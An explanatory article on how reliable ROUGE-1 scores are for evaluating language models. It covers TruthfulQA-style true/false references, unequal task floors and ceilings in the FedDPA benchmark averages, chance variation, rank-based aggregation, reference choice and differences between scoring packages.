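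### Comparing an answer with true and false references

Adding false reference answers can make ROUGE-1 more useful for factual questions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and several false reference answers. (This is Stephanie Lin, not the designer of ROUGE.) One of the benchmark's automatic measures takes the answer's highest ROUGE-1 with any true reference and subtracts its highest ROUGE-1 with any false one. If the difference is positive, the answer counts as truthful.

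The museum question shows why this helps. The true reference is again "The museum opened in 1998", and the false one is "The museum opened in 1989".

| Answer | ROUGE-1, true reference | ROUGE-1, false reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1998 | 0.67 | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| The museum opened in 1989 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 1998 | 0.33 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| In 1998 the museum opened | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
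| The museum opened in 1998 after four years of building work on the old harbour | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

The sign of the difference is right for all five answers, including the wrong one that scored higher than three correct answers in the original comparison. When the two references have the same number of words, both scores have the same denominator, so extra words in the answer make the difference smaller but can't change its sign unless they match one of the references.

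The method works only if someone has predicted the mistake. If nobody predicted the year 1975, the wrong answer "The museum opened in 1975" scores 0.80 against both references, and the difference is 0. The method is therefore better suited to popular misconceptions than to ordinary factual errors, which could be almost anything.

ROUGE-1 can also fail when an answer repeats a misconception in order to correct it. Suppose the false reference is "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and the true one is "Nothing in particular happens". The correct answer "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" scores 0.67 against the false reference and 0 against the true one, so the answer counts as untruthful. A true reference that also mentioned arthritis would reduce the problem, but the word "not" would still have little effect on the score.

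### Which questions suit ROUGE-1

ROUGE-1 works best for questions whose answer is a name or short phrase with one usual form, provided the models have learned to write only that phrase. Under those conditions it behaves much like exact match, but gives partial credit to answers that omit a first name or add a title. It is reasonable for ranking models that differ clearly in accuracy, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

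Dates and quantities are equally short but riskier, and their scores depend on how the reference is written. The wrong answer "23 episodes" earned half marks only because the reference also contained "episodes". Researchers who control the references can avoid this by storing only the number, but they also need to make sure the models reply with only a number.

For models that answer in full sentences, ROUGE-1 recall is often fairer than F1. The long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* has a recall of 1.0 because it contains "1813". However, an answer that listed every year from 1800 to 1820 would too, so recall works only if models give a single answer. A judge handles both cases better, so it is a better choice for comparing a wordy model with a terse one.

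ROUGE-1 is least suited to explanations and opinions, because a good answer doesn't have to resemble the reference. The score can still help detect off-topic answers, but readers need a random baseline to interpret it. Krishnappa and colleagues also recommend reporting the ratio of answer length to reference length, and adjusting for length when the ratio is above two.

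## Whether ROUGE-1 scores can be compared and averaged across tasks

Averaging ROUGE-1 scores across tasks assumes that a point is worth the same on each task. The FedDPA experiments are a good test of this assumption because Yang and colleagues summarized each method by its average over eight tasks. FedDPA-T, the version of FedDPA with the highest averages, was compared with several methods, including FedLoRA, in which each client takes the shared add-on and trains it further on its own data.

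### Floors and ceilings

FedDPA-T scored 30.75 on summarisation, 72.79 on data-to-text and 96.51 on restoring punctuation. These scores don't show that the model punctuates well and summarises badly, because each task has its own floor and practical ceiling. The floor is a score that a model can reach without doing the task, and the ceiling is the typical score of a good answer. Copying the input unchanged probably scores about 97 on the punctuation task, so 96.51 is close to the floor.

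The ceiling for summarisation is low because a good headline can be worded in many ways. In one example from Yang and colleagues, police are seeking a former village chief for allegedly killing political rivals, and the reference headline is "Former chinese village head wanted for political murders". The accurate headline "Police seek former village chief over killing of political rivals" shares three words with it and scores 0.33.

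Summaries written by people don't score high either. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects scores, scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same text. The average ROUGE-L was 28.52 out of 100 for one set of news articles and 24.88 for a set with headline-length summaries. ROUGE-1 would be somewhat higher, and FedDPA's summaries come from a different dataset, but a score of about 30 could be close to what a person would get.

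To see how this affects an average, suppose a task has floor *f* and ceiling *c*, and a model gets a share *q* of the way from one to the other:

score = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*q*.

When two models take the same test, *f* cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the difference is still proportional to the range, *c* − *f*. An average across tasks therefore gives more weight to tasks with a wide range. A model that improves from halfway to three-quarters of the way up the range gains 12.5 points on a label task that runs from 50 to 100, but only 5 points on a summarisation task that runs from 10 to 30.

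Averages for different benchmarks are even harder to compare, because a single task can change which benchmark looks more difficult. FedDPA-T averages 80.22 on the first benchmark and 75.33 on the second, but its average on the second would be 81.70 without summarisation.

### Which tasks decide the lead

FedDPA-T scores 0.79 points higher than FedLoRA on the first benchmark. The table breaks this difference down by task, and its last column gives the gap between the best and worst of the paper's six methods.

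| Task | FedLoRA | FedDPA-T | Difference | Range over six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 77.50 | 80.50 | +3.00 | 11.50 |
| Entailment | 84.00 | 84.50 | +0.50 | 4.50 |
| Data-to-text | 71.49 | 72.79 | +1.30 | 2.46 |
| Restoring punctuation | 96.69 | 96.51 | −0.18 | 1.04 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 73.50 | 73.50 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| Word disambiguation | 65.00 | 62.00 | −3.00 | 10.50 |
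| Coreference | 75.27 | 77.93 | +2.66 | 9.38 |
| Question classification | 92.00 | 94.00 | +2.00 | 5.00 |
| Average | 79.43 | 80.22 | +0.79 | |

Paraphrase detection, word disambiguation and coreference have the widest score ranges, so they influence the averages most. Data-to-text and punctuation are a quarter of the tasks but account for only 7% of the total range, so a method could be the best at both and barely raise its average.

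FedDPA-T's gain over FedLoRA on paraphrase detection and its loss on word disambiguation cancel out. About three-quarters of its lead comes from coreference and question classification. On the five tasks with fixed labels, where each item is worth half a point, FedDPA-T got 789 of 1,000 answers right and FedLoRA got 784.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with FedProx, a different algorithm for training the shared add-on. FedDPA-T led again, by 1.22 points, but its leads on individual tasks changed. Its lead on linguistic acceptability grew from nothing to 7 points, its lead on paraphrase detection fell to half a point, and its 2.66-point lead on coreference became a 1.57-point deficit. The overall result is more consistent than the results for individual tasks, several of which may be mostly due to chance.

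### How much could be chance

A different sample of test items would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a label task with accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 points for 80% accuracy on 200 items. For an average of eight such tasks, it is 2.8/√8, or about 1 point. The standard error for FedDPA's average is probably a little lower, because punctuation scores vary less from item to item.

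Both methods answered the same items, so some of this variation affects them equally and cancels out. If exactly one method is right on a share *d* of the items, the standard error of the difference between their eight-task averages is about √(*d*/1,600). When *d* is 10%, that is 0.8 points, as large as FedDPA-T's lead. The lead would be more than twice its standard error only if *d* were below 2.5%. The paper doesn't report *d*, but anyone with the saved answers could calculate it.

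The evidence is stronger on the second benchmark, where FedDPA-T leads FedLoRA by 2.59 points and is ahead on seven of the eight tasks. With the same assumption about *d*, that lead is more than three standard errors.

One score for the second benchmark is probably a misprint. The paper gives FedDPA-T 91.07 on open-domain question answering, ten points more than any other method. The eight printed scores average 76.58, but the printed average is 75.33, which also appears in two other tables in the paper. Changing 91.07 to 81.07 gives exactly 75.33. This correction reduces FedDPA-T's lead over FedLoRA on question answering from 11.45 points to 1.45. Without it, the task would look like the method's greatest success.

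Two training runs of the same method can also produce different models by chance. Yang and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, their results were stable. Xiang and colleagues trained each method three times on their own benchmarks and found considerable variation. The standard deviation of FedDPA's average ROUGE-1 was between 1.77 and 3.87 points, depending on the benchmark. For FedAvg, which simply averages the clients' add-ons, it reached 6.80 points.

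This variation also makes some of the paper's results uncertain. On one benchmark, FLAME averaged 76.03 and the next-best method 73.17, a lead of about one standard error if the runs were independent. On another, where clients with the same task had different labels, FLAME led by 2.59 points, or about four standard errors. The paper reports significance tests with seven runs per method, but only on the benchmark that uses accuracy.

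The choice of settings can also inflate a lead. FedDPA-T weights the client's own add-on. Yang and colleagues tried three values for this weight, and the main results use the best one for each benchmark, 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Swapping the two values shrinks the lead over FedLoRA from 0.79 to 0.26 on the first benchmark and from 2.59 to 1.36 on the second. If they chose the values using the test scores, the published leads are probably somewhat too large.

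### Rescaling the scores or averaging the ranks

One remedy for unequal ranges is to rescale each score to (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor) before averaging. In this invented example, rescaling changes which model has the highest average.

| Task | Floor | Ceiling | Model A | Model B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50 | 100 | 80 | 74 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Data-to-text | 40 | 80 | 70 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
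| Summarisation | 10 | 35 | 25 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 58.3 | 58.0 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Model A has the higher raw average because it leads by six points on sentiment. Model B has the higher average after rescaling, because its three-point lead on summarisation is large relative to that task's range of 25 points.

The result depends on the floors and ceilings. Researchers can estimate a floor by scoring guesses, copies of the input or answers to other questions. Ceilings are harder to estimate because they require extra human answers to score against the references. If the ceiling for summarisation were set at 100 instead of 35, Model A would win again, by 0.51 to 0.49. The winner changes when that ceiling is about 53.

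In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue that rescaling still doesn't account for how difficult each task is. They recommend combining rankings instead of scores. Ideally, they would use the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that disagrees with the tasks' rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. Finding it can take too long when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks across the tasks. In the example above, Model B ranks first on two tasks and second on one, so it wins by this method too.

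They tested the method on published results from three collections of language tasks: GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24) and XTREME (15). The average score and the Borda count gave the same winner on each collection, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was between 0.82 and 0.92. The rankings differed more lower down, and the system with the third-best average on XTREME came sixth by Borda count. When they used only some of the tasks, the Borda rankings stayed closer to the full result than the rankings by average did.

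Applying the Borda count to FedDPA's first benchmark gives the following results. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks. FedDPA-F is the other version of FedDPA, and FedIT gives every client the same add-on. "Centralised" means training one model on all the data, and "local only" means that clients share nothing.

| Method | Average ROUGE-1 | Position | Average rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
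| FedDPA-T | 80.22 | 1 | 2.38 | 1 |
| FedDPA-F | 79.48 | 2 | 2.75 | 2 |
| FedLoRA | 79.43 | 3 | 3.13 | 3 |
| Centralised | 78.60 | 4 | 4.13 | 5 |
| FedIT | 77.50 | 5 | 4.75 | 6 |
| Local only | 76.64 | 6 | 3.88 | 4 |

The top three stay in the same order, which supports the paper's main conclusion, but local training rises from last place to fourth. It was the best method on data-to-text, punctuation and linguistic acceptability and the worst on entailment, word disambiguation and coreference, but the average makes it look like a poor method overall.

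Ranks have drawbacks too. They ignore the size of a lead, so FedLoRA's 0.18-point advantage over FedDPA-T on punctuation counts as a win, even though it is almost certainly noise. They can also depend on which other methods are included. Local and centralised training each beat the other on four tasks, so they would tie in a direct comparison. Local training ranks higher only because of how the other four methods scored.

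Reporting every task separately avoids these problems, and with eight tasks it takes only one table. Listing each task's floor and the standard error of the difference would show readers which leads are meaningful. Readers who still want a single winner can choose weights that suit their purpose. For example, a company that needs a model to write product descriptions could give word disambiguation little weight.

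### Other references, other rankings

Scores for free text also depend on which of many acceptable answers the dataset contains. *References Matter* measures this on three summarisation datasets that have several human summaries of each document. The researchers picked one human summary per document at random as the reference, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings with one another using Kendall's τ. The table gives the results for ROUGE-1.

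| Dataset | Documents | Human summaries of each | Systems | Average τ | Lowest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 20 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| DUC2004 | 489 news articles | mostly 4 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

With a τ of 0.51, two sets of references rank about three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the same order. On SummEval, some sets of references produced rankings unrelated to each other.

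The researchers suggest that DUC2004 was so stable because its summaries are limited to 75 characters. Larger gaps between the systems' scores probably also helped. Using all the references, the same four language models had ROUGE-1 scores of 37.44 to 47.69 on DUC2004, but 35.86 to 37.50 on SummEval. DUC2004 also has almost five times as many documents as SummEval.

The four models also ranked differently on each dataset, although the task was always summarisation. A small Llama 3 model came first on SummEval and last on the other two. GPT-4o came first on GUMSum, but human raters gave it the lowest marks there for relevance and coherence. All four models' marks were close, however.

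Differences between references can be larger than differences between systems. The researchers scored each human summary in SummEval against the others of the same article. The best and worst human summaries of an article typically differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points, while the models' summaries differed by less than 20. The researchers caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reference sets differ. They also scored the summaries that originally came with the articles against the ten added later, and the originals did worse than nearly every model on measures of word overlap.

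More references make the rankings more stable, but on SummEval ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. But BERTScore was not always more stable than ROUGE. On GUMSum, its average τ with one reference was only 0.17.

In FedDPA, this problem affects summarisation and data-to-text much more than tasks answered with a label, which usually have only one right answer. The six methods' summarisation scores range from 27.13 to 30.75, so a different set of equally good reference headlines could easily change how the methods rank.

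### Errors and settings in the software

Two scores are also hard to compare if they come from different software. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE. Only 5% list their settings, and 35% name the package they used. Of those that name a package, 76% name one with scoring errors.

To measure how the settings affect ROUGE-1, Grusky used the first three sentences of each article in a large news dataset as its summary and scored the same summaries under different settings. The table shows how the score changed from a baseline of F1 without stemming.

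| Change | Effect on ROUGE-1 (points) |
|---|---|
| Turn on stemming | +1.68 |
| Remove stopwords | −2.21 |
| Give recall slightly more weight than precision | +1.33 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 |

For comparison, the average difference between the top five models on that dataset was 0.50 points. The summarisers BART and PEGASUS have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17, but according to Grusky, only the PEGASUS team used stemming. If stemming added about as much to BART's score as it did in this test, BART would score well above PEGASUS.

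Grusky also compared 17 packages with the original program on about 13,000 summaries. The worst error was in a package that treats every character as a word. This error raised the ROUGE-1 score of the first-three-sentences method from 40.34 to 73.89, 26 points above the best published model.

The 76% figure overstates the problem for ROUGE-1, though. Of the 755 papers behind it, 183 name Google's rouge-score. Without stemming, that package's ROUGE-1 matched the original program's on every summary, and with stemming it differed on 14% of them. Another 221 papers name a Microsoft package that computes only ROUGE-L. The test also counts any difference as an error, however small. Researchers who use rouge-score without stemming can therefore trust its ROUGE-1 for individual answers, but its averages may vary slightly with its bootstrapping option, which resamples the answers at random without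 a fixed seed.

Changing the ROUGE-1 settings affects some tasks in a mixed benchmark more than others. Stemming rarely changes scores on one-word labels, but if it raised the score on one summarisation task out of eight by 1.68 points, the average would rise by 0.21. Reporting recall on that task could raise the average by about 1.4 points, more than FedDPA-T's lead over FedLoRA on the first benchmark.

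### When "ROUGE-1" means recall

Even the formula for a ROUGE score can vary. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a model learns to follow instructions for new tasks. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on Super-NaturalInstructions and scored it every ten training steps on 120 items from tasks it had not seen. They plot ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on the same graph, but their appendix defines ROUGE-1 as the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, which is recall, and ROUGE-L as an F-score.

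Recall does not penalize length, so on a yes-or-no task the answer "yes no" gets full marks on every item. If training only teaches a model to leave out unnecessary words, its F1 will rise while its recall stays the same. A reader who assumes both lines in the graph are F-scores could mistake a change in length for a change in quality.

He et al. found that ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and exact match all fluctuated too much from one checkpoint to the next. They preferred the model's loss, which measures how improbable the reference answer is under the model. But some of the fluctuation probably came from sampling answers at a temperature of 0.9, which adds considerable randomness, so the same checkpoint could produce a different answer each time. With 120 items, a single answer that changes from wrong to right moves the average by 0.83 points. The loss doesn't have this problem because it is calculated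 without generating an answer.

### Comparisons that remain reliable

ROUGE-1 is most reliable for comparing two systems on the same task, with the same references and scoring code. Both systems then have the same floor and ceiling, and researchers can compare their scores item by item. They still need enough items to rule out chance, and they should check that neither system is losing points only because of its format or length.

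It is reasonable to compare two methods by their average scores over the same set of tasks when one method's lead is much larger than its standard error and holds on most of the tasks. FedDPA-T's lead over FedLoRA comes closer to meeting these conditions on the second benchmark than on the first.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. FedDPA-T averages 80.22 and 75.33 in Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, while FedDPA averages 70.25, 75.33 and 70.34 in Xiang and colleagues' benchmarks. The averages differ because the tasks and the base model changed between 2024 and 2026, not because the method got worse, and the matching 75.33s are a coincidence. To compare a new system with an older one, researchers need to run both on the same items or rescore the older system's saved answers with their own code. Scoring takes very little computing time, so the main obstacle is that few teams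 publish their models' answers.
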